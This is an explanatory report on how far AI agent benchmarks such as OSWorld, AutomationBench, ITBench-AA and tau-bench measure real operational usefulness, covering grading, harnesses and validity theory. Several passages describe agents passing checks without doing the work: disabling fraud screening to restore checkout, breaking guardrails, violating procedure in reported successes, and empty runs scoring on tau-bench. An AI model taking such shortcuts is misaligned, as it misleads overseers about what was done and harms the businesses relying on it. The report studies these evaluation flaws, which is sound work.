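# Validity of AI agent benchmarks as measures of end-to-end operational usefulness

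## What a benchmark score would have to show about operational work

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks in steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or a programming interface (API). A benchmark for agents is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring them. Researchers have built benchmarks around shopping websites, desktop computers, code repositories, customer support and IT operations, and most report one headline number, which is how often a task ended in the right state. Developers use that number to compare models, and buyers use it to choose between products. An organisation that wants to hand over real work needs to know the agent's operational usefulness, meaning how far it can take a job from request to accepted result, within its permissions and budget, without doing harm or leaving hidden rework for somebody else.

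### A failed checkout

Suppose an online shop screens card payments for fraud. An engineer reconfigures the checkout service to send payments to a new screening service, but mistypes the address. Checkout can't reach the new service, so every order fails. The shop asks an agent to restore checkout.

The model acts on the shop's systems through a layer of software called the harness (some writers say scaffold), which gives it tools, runs the commands it issues, returns the results and stops it after a set number of steps or minutes. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, which here includes the checkout service, its configuration, the logs and the orders database. In a benchmark, the environment is often a simulated copy. The end state is the condition of the environment when the agent stops. A grader turns the end state into a pass or a fail. Here it could be a script that places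 a test order and looks for a paid order in the database. The trace, or trajectory, is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions, its stated reasons and the tool results.

Benchmark makers have good reasons to grade the end state. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. The agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. Grading the end state also allows for different solutions. An engineer could repair a checkout service by correcting a wrong address or restoring the old configuration, and a grader that required one sequence of commands would fail competent work. Anthropic also notes that checks written in code are fast, cheap and reproducible.

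Some benchmarks report a success rate without checking the end state. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) sorts well-known benchmarks by what they grade. WebArena (websites), OSWorld (desktops) and AndroidWorld (phones) grade the state that the agent leaves behind. In MedAgentBench, a simulated health-record system, whenever the agent tries to write to a record, the tool replies that the request succeeded, although no code performs the write, and the grader then scores the request. The MedAgentBench paper documents this deliberate simplification, but nothing the agent reads discloses it. A high score on those write tasks therefore shows that the agent can compose the right request, but not that it would notice a failed write.

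The success rate itself is simple. For *N* tasks with *R* runs each, let *y* be 1 if the grader passes run *r* of task *i*, and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{NR}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R} y_{i,r}$$

Two agents can have the same benchmark score but differ in how reliably they complete a given task. If a benchmark runs each of forty tasks five times, an agent that always passes thirty tasks and always fails the other ten scores 75%. An agent that passes every task about three times in four scores about the same, but the two differ sharply on pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all of *k* attempts at the same task. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about how agents behave. One design may reach a given score through heavy and costly reasoning, and another through extensive retrieval that makes it slow to respond.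 In one of the studies they collect, two designs scored alike on single requests, but their response times over the later turns of a conversation differed by a factor of 4.2 because they reused earlier results differently.

### The whole job, and the part an end-state check covers

An on-call engineer who took the checkout job would first find out what is failing, when it started, and what changed just before. The engineer would then choose an action, carry it out within the limits of permissions and budget, and check that orders go through. If the change made things worse, the engineer would have to undo it. Colleagues would also expect a record of what changed and why. An end-state check tests some of these stages much better than others.

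| Stage | In the checkout job | What an end-state check can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Read the logs and the recent configuration changes | Nothing, unless the task asks for a written diagnosis |
| Choose an action | Correct the address, restore the old configuration, or switch screening off | Only those consequences of the choice that still show at the end |
| Act within permissions and budget | Edit the checkout configuration and nothing else, in the time allowed | Lasting changes elsewhere, if the grader looks for them; not data read or money spent |
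| Check the effect | Place an order and watch the error rate | Usually nothing, since checked and unchecked repairs leave the same state |
| Undo a wrong change | Return to the earlier configuration if errors continue | Damage that remains, not damage during the run |
| Leave a record | Write in the incident ticket what changed and why | Whether a note exists, if the grader reads the ticket |

If the agent switches fraud screening off, orders go through again, the test order succeeds, and the run passes, just as it would if the agent had corrected the address. Adding a check that screening is still on would make this run fail, so some of the apparent weakness of end-state grading comes from the particular script. But checking the final state cannot detect events that leave no trace in it, such as an unnecessary look through the customer table or ten extra minutes of downtime during a restart.

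A run may produce passing results and still end badly. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which compares failures caused by models with failures caused by harnesses, counts a coding run that passes the official tests as a task success even if the software behind the agent later exits abnormally, but does not count it as a clean run.

### Validity belongs to the inference

Psychologists faced the same gap between score and conclusion when they tested people. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) argues that researchers validate "a principle for making inferences" from a test, not the test itself. People can draw several inferences from the same test, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others. The paper also distinguishes two reasons for caring about a test. An employer may use a block-manipulation test only because it predicts something else the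 employer cares about, whereas the behaviour tested in a work sample may be the very thing the employer wants. The checkout task is close to a work sample, which gives agent benchmarks an advantage over multiple-choice questions about computing, but only for the parts of the job that the task includes and the grader scores.

Forty years later Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of what scores mean and of the actions people base on them, and that the various kinds of validity are parts of one judgement. According to NCME's *Testing Standards* page, three American associations for education, psychology and measurement jointly publish the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing. The current edition, from 2014, likewise defines validity as the extent to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a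 particular use. Shepard (2016) defends treating interpretation and use as a single idea, while other theorists object that this confuses what a score means with whether to act on it. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent has to answer both questions, so the dispute matters little to them.

Messick names two ways a score can mislead, and both apply readily to agent benchmarks. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. The script that places one test order but doesn't check fraud screening has this problem. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores are affected by things unrelated to that ability. A harness that cuts off long log files makes the checkout task harder for reasons unrelated to the agent's skill at repair, while a file name that reveals the fault makes it easier.

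Part of the evidence that a success rate measures operational ability must come from the content of the tasks. Operational work is broad, and a benchmark made up only of configuration errors does not represent it. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) links representativeness to the choice of work domains, because each domain has its own knowledge, objects and standards of acceptance. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds that a task must be solvable and must also follow the workflow that professionals actually use. A checkout task that gives the agent the one faulty file leaves out most of the diagnosis.

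Evidence about how the agent did the work comes from the trace. Two agents might restore the old configuration, one because the log shows failed connections to the new address and the other because undoing the last change often helps. The grader passes both, but the second is likely to fail when the next fault has a different cause. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) separates the question of whether an agent succeeded from whether the information it acquired supported the result. Agents can also reach the correct end state through a faulty procedure. According to *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Cao, Driouich and Thomas found that agents had violated procedural integrity in 27% to 78% of reported successes. The range is too wide to give a rate for agents in general, but even its lower end is more than a quarter of the passes.

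Internal consistency is the degree to which results on separate tasks correlate. If repairing incidents is one ability, agents that pass one incident task should tend to pass others of similar difficulty. If passing depends instead on which tool a task requires, the average score mixes several abilities and describes none of them well. Outsiders need task-by-task results to check this, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) finds that benchmark documentation offers little such evidence for the intended interpretation of scores. Cronbach and Meehl observed that a high correlation can count for or against an interpretation, depending on the theory, and results on a benchmark meant to cover operations broadly should show some variety across tasks.

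The remaining evidence comes from outside the benchmark, including from comparisons with other benchmarks. Benchmarks should rank models more similarly when they measure the same thing than when they measure different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among capability benchmarks, rankings often correlated as strongly across concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, as within one concept. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, correlated more strongly than benchmarks on the same subject. The study left out multi-turn tasks to save computing, so its results don't cover agents, but they do show that a benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures.

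The other form compares scores with outcomes that matter in themselves. This is sometimes impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets such comparisons aside because no accepted standard measure exists for the properties it studies. Operations teams can more easily make these comparisons because they can check whether a fault came back within a week, whether a reviewer accepted the change, and how many hours people spent on corrections. Outcome measures need scrutiny too. If a team judges agents by how fast they close tickets, an agent can do well without resolving the underlying problems.

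### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives some indication of how much of this evidence benchmark makers supply, though it covers language-model benchmarks in general. The review started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened them for relevance and left 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. The reviewers coded each article for the phenomenon the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the article's claims.

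Most articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used constructed tasks at least in part. Only 16.0% of the articles included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the benchmark measures what its makers say it measures. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is the comparison someone considering using agents would want most.

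These figures describe common practice and don't measure the quality of any one benchmark. The sample excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review and ends before the agent benchmarks of 2025 and 2026. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 (1 is perfect). The decimals are therefore not very reliable, but the large gaps would remain even with considerable coding error.

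Bean and colleagues recommend, among other things, that benchmark makers precisely define the phenomenon they want to measure, choose tasks that represent it, report uncertainty, study the errors and openly argue for the benchmark's validity. They apply their checklist to GSM8K and judge it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics problems. They are more cautious about treating the same score as a measure of logical reasoning. Readers could similarly overextend an agent's score on a set of tasks into a claim that it can do a whole job.

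### Three claims that one score may have to carry

People can cite a 75% success rate as evidence that one model outperforms another, that an agent can do a certain kind of task, or that the agent can be put to work in a particular workplace. Each claim requires all the evidence for the previous one, plus additional evidence.

To say that one model beats another, an evaluator needs the same tasks, budget and harness for both. Agents combine a model with a harness, so a difference between two agents with different harnesses may owe nothing to the models. The evaluator also needs enough runs. Suppose two agents pass 75 and 71 of 100 tasks, with one run each. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

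$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{100} + \frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{100}} \approx 0.063$$

and the 95% interval for the four-point lead runs from about −8 to +16 points. Comparing the agents task by task usually narrows it, but a lead of this size on 100 tasks is weak evidence of anything. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises evaluators to state the intended interpretation, the conditions of testing and the decision at stake before they treat a gap in scores as a gap in ability. A ranking is forgiving in one respect: a grader that flatters both agents equally leaves their order intact.

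The same leniency does not apply to the claim that an agent can do such tasks, because that claim depends on the level of the score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits the inference into two conditions. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity requires that the grader passes a run if and only if the task succeeded. If the simulated shop automatically restores its old configuration after ten minutes, an agent that does nothing will pass, so task validity fails. If the grader accepts any new row in the orders database, paid or unpaid, outcome validity fails. Even when both conditions hold, the evaluator has to show that the tasks represent a wider class and that the result holds for tasks in that class that are not in the benchmark. Rankings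 do not always carry over. In a competition that Patel and colleagues describe, public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 for planning but had no detectable relation for execution.

Putting the agent to work brings in the particular shop, with its own permissions, traffic and customers. Messick held that applied use calls for specific evidence of relevance to the purpose and of utility in the setting, meaning benefits set against costs. A small calculation shows why the success rate cannot provide the second of these. Let *p* be the chance of success on the shop's own incidents, *v* the value of a successful repair and *c* the cost of a failed one. Ignoring the price of running the agent, delegation pays only if

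$$p\,v > (1-p)\,c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{c}{v} < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At *p* = 0.75 the right-hand side is 3, so the loss from a failed repair can be at most three times the value of a successful one. An agent that fails by stopping and calling an engineer will often meet that condition, but one with the same success rate that fails by switching off fraud screening overnight may not. The benchmark estimates *p* for its own tasks but does not estimate *c*, which depends on how the agent fails, how soon somebody notices and whether the damage can be undone. The shop has to estimate *c* on its own systems, starting with incidents where a failure would do little damage.

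## Which tasks the benchmarks contain and how they are scored

Agent benchmarks fall into four groups by what the agent operates: websites, a desktop computer, business software reached through APIs, or malfunctioning IT systems. The checkout job belongs in the last group, though an agent doing it might also have to change a setting in a web console or find a policy in someone's inbox. The benchmarks also differ in how much of a task the agent must get right to earn any credit. On AutomationBench, for example, the best published results range from 56% to 94% depending on what counts as success.

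### Websites

Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, compare their benchmark with seven others. They describe WebArena as four web applications running in containers, with a grader that checks the end state. WebArena tasks require little coordination between applications, and the agent does not have to look up any company rules. In WorkArena, the agent does office work in a browser on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle IT requests and other internal services.

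The number of tasks in a benchmark is poor evidence of how many kinds of work it covers. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) count 812 tasks in WebArena and 16,833 in WorkArena. They matched a sample of each to a catalogue of human work. WebArena covered 39.1% of the job categories and 43.9% of the work activities, while WorkArena covered 26.1% and 22.0%. The researchers also note that some very large benchmarks consist mostly of similar tasks.

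Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, does not currently run WebArena or WorkArena on new releases. Its *ITBench-AA Benchmark* lists some forty evaluations, including two from the tau-bench family, but not these two or AppWorld. A buyer who is shown a WebArena or WorkArena score should therefore find out who ran the test, when, and with which harness.

### Desktops, and Epoch AI's review of OSWorld

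XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld in April 2024. The agent gets a virtual machine running Ubuntu Linux and an instruction, such as to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. It sees the screen or a text description of it, and sends short Python programs that move the mouse and press keys. When it stops, a script compares the state of the machine with the target. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent passes those by saying so. The full set has 369 tasks, but eight depend on Google Drive and often fail to start. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, evaluators may leave those eight out, which is why many results refer to 361 tasks.

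Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, had one reviewer inspect and classify every task in the benchmark and a second check a random sample. Most tasks need fewer than ten actions (clicks, text entries or keyboard commands), and the median is six. Turning the background of an already open image green takes six, for example. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions and 5% need more than 50. One long task, marking students' multiple-choice tests and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104. XLANG Lab's testers, who were college students, needed a median of two minutes per task. Epoch AI found the tasks realistic, but most are a small part of a larger activity.

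An agent can complete about 15% of OSWorld's tasks just by typing commands in a terminal. In a further 30%, commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. For example, one task is to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would use the spreadsheet program, but an agent can run a few lines of Python on the file, and the grader will accept the result. That is fine for an employer who only wants the cells filled, but it means nearly half of OSWorld provides little evidence about how well an agent would operate, for instance, an old accounting program with no scripting interface. Epoch AI also found that agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher than agents limited to the graphical interface.

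In many OSWorld tasks, the hardest part was working out what the instruction meant. One instruction is to align the first text box on three slides to the right, centre and left respectively. This could mean moving the boxes or moving the text inside them, and on two of the slides the boxes are grouped. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this was too ambiguous to be fair. Since people passed about 72% of OSWorld tasks, the reviewers suggest that ambiguity affects at most 28%. The true share could be higher, because people may have guessed correctly on some ambiguous tasks. The score therefore combines skill at interpreting vague requests, which is useful in an assistant, with skill at using a computer.

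About 10% of the tasks have errors serious enough to make them invalid, such as a wrong reference answer or an unclear instruction. Epoch AI considers this rate ordinary for an AI benchmark. About 10% of the tasks rely on live websites and can become harder or impossible when a site changes.

OSWorld's instructions also keep changing. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that about ten people spent roughly two months dealing with some 300 reported problems, even though the team had spent more than 400 hours on checks before the first release. Websites had changed their layouts or begun to block automated visitors, and the graders had failed to recognise some correct solutions. XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the graders and rewrote instructions only where it had to, but Epoch AI found that the July 2025 release altered most of the instructions and that the team has changed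 about another 10% since. In either case, scores from 2024 and 2026 come from different tests, and part of any improvement may come from the repairs.

When Epoch AI wrote its review, the best agents scored almost 70%. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, ranked an agent framework from the company Intelligence Indeed first, at 90.2%. The best model without such a framework was Claude Fable 5, at 86.0%. Both scores came from single runs with a limit of 100 steps. Both are well above the human figure, but that figure came from students, some of whom were probably learning unfamiliar programs. The highest score an honest agent could reach is unknown. It could not be much above 90% if all the invalid tasks marked correct work as wrong, but some of the faulty graders are too lenient.

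### OSWorld 2.0 and the gap between full and partial completion

XLANG Lab and its collaborators designed a second benchmark around much longer work. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) reports these differences from the original:

| | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 369, or 361 without Google Drive | 108 |
| Median time for a person | About 2 minutes | About 1.6 hours |
| Typical length of an agent's run | About 30 steps | 318 tool calls for Claude Opus 4.7 |
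| Applications or services used per task | 1.35 | 2.44 |
| Websites | Live sites in some tasks | 31 sites hosted by the benchmark |
| Scoring | Pass or fail | An average of 27.25 checkpoints per task |

In one task the agent submits an expense claim. It has to follow a guide to an old reimbursement portal, collect receipts from an email account and charges from a bank site, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user. A language model plays the user, working from a fixed set of facts. This task is much closer to office work than recolouring an image, but only ten of the benchmark's 108 tasks change while the agent is working, and only six test whether it asks the user when it should.

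The tasks are also less closely based on professional work than their subjects suggest. About 90% came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and their own use of the software, and took ideas from online discussions and their own work. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to do at scale. Two other people completed each task to check that it was solvable and that the scoring made sense. These checks are good evidence that the tasks work as tests, but weaker evidence that an accountant or engineer would consider them a fair sample of the job.

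The grader compares the final state of the files, applications and websites with the checkpoints, in no fixed order. Most checks are ordinary code. Language models judge the rest, such as whether an edited image meets the visual requirements, and these judgements make up 11.53% of the total score. XLANG Lab moved away from a single pass-or-fail score because it gives zero both to an agent that achieved nothing and to one that missed only the last step.

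The benchmark therefore has two headline numbers. Let $c_i$ be the share of credit that the agent earns on task $i$, out of $N$ tasks. Full completion *F* counts only the tasks on which every checkpoint passes, while the partial score *P* averages the credit:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c_i = 1], \qquad P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

An agent that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints adds 96% of a task to *P* and nothing to *F*. At release, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a full completion rate of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 was at the top of Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard with 44.3% and 77.7%. The two numbers together also show how far the agent got on the tasks it did not finish, since the average credit on those is

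$$\frac{P-F}{1-F}$$

On the tasks they didn't finish, Opus 4.8 earned an average of about 43% of the credit and Opus 5 about 60%. Opus 5 finished more than twice as many tasks as Opus 4.8, but still left more than half incomplete.

Agents can rank differently on partial score and on the share of tasks finished. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but finished fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). The gap between the two measures also widens as tasks get longer. In the release tests, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison finished any task longer than about two and three-quarter hours, although partial scores stayed high.

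Partial credit helps developers see progress and find weak points. The value of a partly completed task to an employer depends on what is missing or wrong and how easily someone can tell. If an expense claim lacks one receipt and the portal flags it, a colleague can add the receipt in a minute. A claim with every receipt but the wrong total might earn nearly the same credit, but someone would have to check the whole claim to find the mistake. The full-completion rate is more relevant for work the agent will do without review.

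The latest OSWorld 2.0 scores don't support a ranking of models because testers ran the benchmark in different ways. Snorkel AI's leaderboard has two entries for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, the 44.3% above and 31.4%. Steel, which tracks results from several sources, attributes the lower one to a run by Snorkel AI itself. Steel also lists partial-credit scores for newer models, all well over half of the available credit: 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with modified tasks and grading. OpenAI and Google used only the tasks that work offline, and Google reported the best of three runs.

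### Business software through APIs

An agent that works through APIs sends structured requests to a program without seeing its screen. In tau-bench and its successors, the agent usually plays a customer-service representative who must follow company policy. Shepard and Salimans describe the current version, τ³-bench, as four simulated domains in which each task stays within a single application and is graded on its end state. Artificial Analysis runs two of the tau benchmarks. In τ²-Bench Telecom, the agent and a simulated customer must both act to fix a phone service. In τ³-Banking, the agent must find the relevant rules in a large, unstructured collection of documents. AppWorld has 732 tasks across nine simulated apps. Its tasks require coordination between apps, but the agent receives the API descriptions at the start and has no company rules to follow.

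AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, has 600 public tasks and a private set used for the official scores. The tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. The agent has to search for the right functions among about 500 in 47 simulated apps, and may take up to 50 steps. At release, Claude Opus 4.7 used about 13 steps and 30 tool calls per task.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes an example task in which an agent receives a message that the company has closed a deal with Meridian Corp, and must record the deal and notify the right team. Three customers have similar names. A spreadsheet contains two exchange rates, of which only the newer is valid, and an email specifies which team should hear about customers of each size. The customer's parent company also has an unresolved critical support case, so the agent must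 notify the support team as well. The grader makes six checks, and an agent that passes only five scores zero. Three checks cover required actions, such as sending the executive team an email with the deal's name and its value of $156,000. The other three confirm that the agent did not send the notice to teams that shouldn't have it.

Shepard and Salimans grade only the end state because more than one route can be correct, which is also Anthropic's reason. They give no partial credit, arguing that businesses don't want partly completed workflows. They also check for things that should not happen, so that an agent can't pass by emailing everybody.

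The best model passed 9.9% of tasks in April 2026. By late November, the top entry on Zapier's leaderboard had reached 56.3%, and the best results by department ranged from 43.3% in human resources to 68.0% in marketing and operations. Zapier used language models to turn workflows that customers had complained about into tasks, then made the easy ones harder by adding outdated records and misleading names, so these scores don't estimate the share of ordinary office automation that an agent can handle. On a separate set of simple workflows, even the small model Haiku passed 97%. With hints about which functions to call, small models passed roughly 80% to 100% of the regular tasks, so most of the difficulty lies in finding the right information and functions.

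The same benchmark also shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes a version with 657 private tasks and nearly 12,000 checks, or about 18 per task. The checks are either objectives or guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. A task's score is the share of objectives the agent achieves, or zero if it breaks a guardrail. In late November, Gemini 4 Neon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* with 79.3%. Without the penalty for broken guardrails, it achieved 94% of the objectives. Zapier and Artificial Analysis ran their tests separately, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole difference between 56% and 79%. The drop from 94% to 79% does come from the guardrails, which the model broke quite often even though it achieved nearly all the objectives.

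EnterpriseOps-Gym, built by ServiceNow's research group with two Canadian partners, tests agents in eight areas of company administration and counts a task as passed only if every check passes. According to Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), it has 1,117 tasks, 512 tools and 164 database tables, and the grader queries the final state of the database. Runs are short. Claude Fable 5, the leader at launch in July 2026, averaged 6.5 turns and passed 79% of the individual checks but only 51% of the tasks. Across models, scores were lowest in human resources (26%) and IT service management (28%), where tasks involve more policy, and highest in email (58%).

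In one sample task, the agent must prepare for an external audit by creating a folder with four documents, sharing it with two auditors until a certain date, marking two incidents as resolved but not closed, and deleting an old budget report. The listed checks cover the incidents, the folder, the number of files and the auditors' access, but not the figures in the documents or the deletion of the report, so an agent could pass while leaving part of the request undone.

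### IT operations

*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 scenarios in site reliability engineering (SRE), security and compliance, and IT cost management. SRE is the work of keeping software services healthy and repairing them when they fail. The best agents in 2025 resolved 11.4% of the SRE scenarios, 25.2% of the security and compliance scenarios, and 25.8% of the cost scenarios, excluding tasks about spotting unusual spending.

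In May 2026, Artificial Analysis and IBM published *ITBench-AA*, a version of ITBench for testing new models. It has 59 site reliability engineering tasks, of which 40 are public. Each is a recorded incident on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The agent gets a folder containing alerts, logs, performance measurements and a map of how the services depend on each other. It searches these files with text commands for up to 100 turns, then submits a list of the components that caused the incident. In one public task, users can't reach a shop's front page, and the correct answer is a network rule that blocks all traffic to it.

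The grader compares the agent's list with the true causes. Let *TP* be the number of listed components that are true causes, and *FP* the number that are not. Then

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{TP}{TP + FP} & \text{if the list includes every true cause} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an incident has two true causes. An agent that lists only those two scores 1. If it also lists one component that wasn't a cause, it scores 2/3, and with four such components it scores 1/3. If it misses either true cause, it scores 0, even if it names the other. The benchmark runs each task three times and averages all the scores.

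The rule penalizes a missed cause more than a false lead, which makes sense when an engineer will read the list. The engineer can dismiss a false lead quickly, but a missed cause may keep the service down. If the agent acted on the list itself, a false lead would do more harm, because the agent might restart or reconfigure something healthy. The average score also doesn't show which kind of mistake an agent makes. By late November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, 56.2%, up from 47% for the leader in May. If every incident had two causes, an agent could reach 56.2% by giving a perfect list in 56% of runs, or by naming both causes plus one wrong component in 84% of runs.

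ITBench-AA grades diagnosis from recorded data and includes no repair. In the checkout incident, the agent would earn full marks by naming the faulty configuration. It could not place a test order to check a hypothesis, and it would not have to correct the address or confirm that orders recovered. The score therefore reflects how well the agent gathers evidence, the first stage of the job, and only indirectly how well it chooses an action. Benchmarks in which agents repair live systems have to handle problems that do not arise with recorded data.

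How high a model scores on ITBench-AA also depends on the harness, which Artificial Analysis keeps the same for every model. In *StarHarness*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) kept the models unchanged and had a coding agent improve the harness, for instance by clarifying tool descriptions, removing empty values that the software rejected and documenting unstated tool conventions. With GPT-5.4, the score on the 40 public ITBench-AA tasks rose from 40.0% to 75.0%. The score rose from 23.3% to 43.7% on the IT service tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym, and from 57.1% to 83.2% on finance tasks in AutomationBench, using the rule that gives credit for objectives. Scores also rose by 15 to 32 points on tasks not used in the tuning.

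The new harness also closed the gap between GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on ITBench-AA. They scored 50.8% and 33.1% with the original harness, and both scored about 79% with the new one. A company with the time to adapt a harness to its own systems may therefore get much better results than those on a leaderboard, and may find that a cheaper model is good enough.

### How the tasks compare with the jobs people do

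Wang and colleagues compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with O*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations and the activities each involves. A language model matched a sample of 10,288 tasks to 23 job families and 41 work activities. Agreement was about 90% on 90 examples that two people also checked. The researchers then compared the distribution of tasks with US figures for employment and pay.

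The benchmarks concentrate heavily on computer and mathematical work, which employs 7.6% of US workers. Management accounts for 1.4% of the matches between tasks and job families, although 88% of managers' tasks are digital. Legal work accounts for 0.3%, although 70% of its tasks are digital. Dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs, is nearly absent. The benchmarks favour getting information and working with computers, which Wang and colleagues estimate at 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when they weight activities by their importance in each job. They attribute the imbalance to benchmark makers' preference for work that is easy to describe in an instruction and easy to check. End-state grading is also biased towards such work, because a script can confirm that a record changed much more easily than it can confirm that a manager made a sensible decision.

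Together the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the job families and 85.4% of the activities, but a category counts as covered if even one task matches it. A task can also be relevant to a category without being representative of it. More than a quarter of the tasks (27.0%) involve only one activity, whereas the checkout job would require several.

National employment is a reasonable standard for judging the field as a whole, but not for a particular buyer. A company that wants help with incidents doesn't care how few benchmarks cover legal work. The large number of computing tasks shouldn't reassure it either, because that category combines writing software with running it, and the 43 benchmarks don't include ITBench. They also omit AutomationBench, EnterpriseOps-Gym and OSWorld 2.0, which fill some of the gaps. In OSWorld 2.0, for example, document preparation has the largest share of the tasks'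 estimated economic value, at 23.8%, ahead of software and databases at 17.8%.

For someone choosing evidence about a particular job, the differences between the four groups matter more than the overall balance:

| Group | What the tasks sample | What they omit or barely touch |
|---|---|---|
| Web: WebArena, WorkArena | Finding information and completing office tasks in a browser | In WebArena, company rules and most work across several systems |
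| Desktop: OSWorld, OSWorld-Verified, OSWorld 2.0 | In the first two, short tasks in Linux programs; in OSWorld 2.0, workflows that mostly take a person over an hour | In the first two, Windows and Microsoft Office; in OSWorld 2.0, all but a few cases of asking the user or reacting to new events |
| API: tau-bench family, AppWorld, AutomationBench, EnterpriseOps-Gym | Looking up and changing business records, often under written rules | Work through a graphical interface; in AutomationBench, asking for clarification and the quality of the final reply |
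| IT operations: ITBench, ITBench-AA | In ITBench, incidents, compliance and cost management; in ITBench-AA, finding the causes of recorded incidents | In ITBench-AA, carrying out a repair, checking that it worked and undoing it if it did not |

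## Whether a pass means the task was done

The scores in the previous section are only as accurate as the graders that produced them. Epoch AI found serious errors in about a tenth of OSWorld's tasks, and other researchers have reviewed individual runs to see how often the grader was wrong. A grader can pass a run that didn't do the task (a false pass) or fail a run that did (a false fail). False passes are more dangerous for someone about to give an agent real work, because they hide failures. They are also harder to find, and two of the reviews below didn't look for them.

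### An agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues designed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to test two conditions, that only an agent with the target skill can solve a task and that only real success earns a pass. They based it on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience of building benchmarks. When they applied it to ten benchmarks, seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten left out information that readers need to interpret the scores.

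The best-known case of agents passing without doing the task is the airline part of tau-bench. In 38% of its tasks, the customer wants something that the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent refuses and leaves the database unchanged. The grader counts an unchanged database as success, so an agent that only returns empty replies passes all these tasks and scores 38%, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. In the retail part, only 6% of the tasks have this weakness.

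The refusal tasks do test whether an agent gives in and changes the ticket. But an agent passes them whether it considers the request and refuses or doesn't respond at all. They also inflate the average score. An agent that scores 60% on the airline tasks and passes every refusal task has passed only 22 of every 62 remaining tasks, or 35%.

The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, has the same weakness. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the graders of 146 airline and banking tasks and found that 23 gave full marks to an empty run. All 23 are in the airline set, which has only about 50 tasks.

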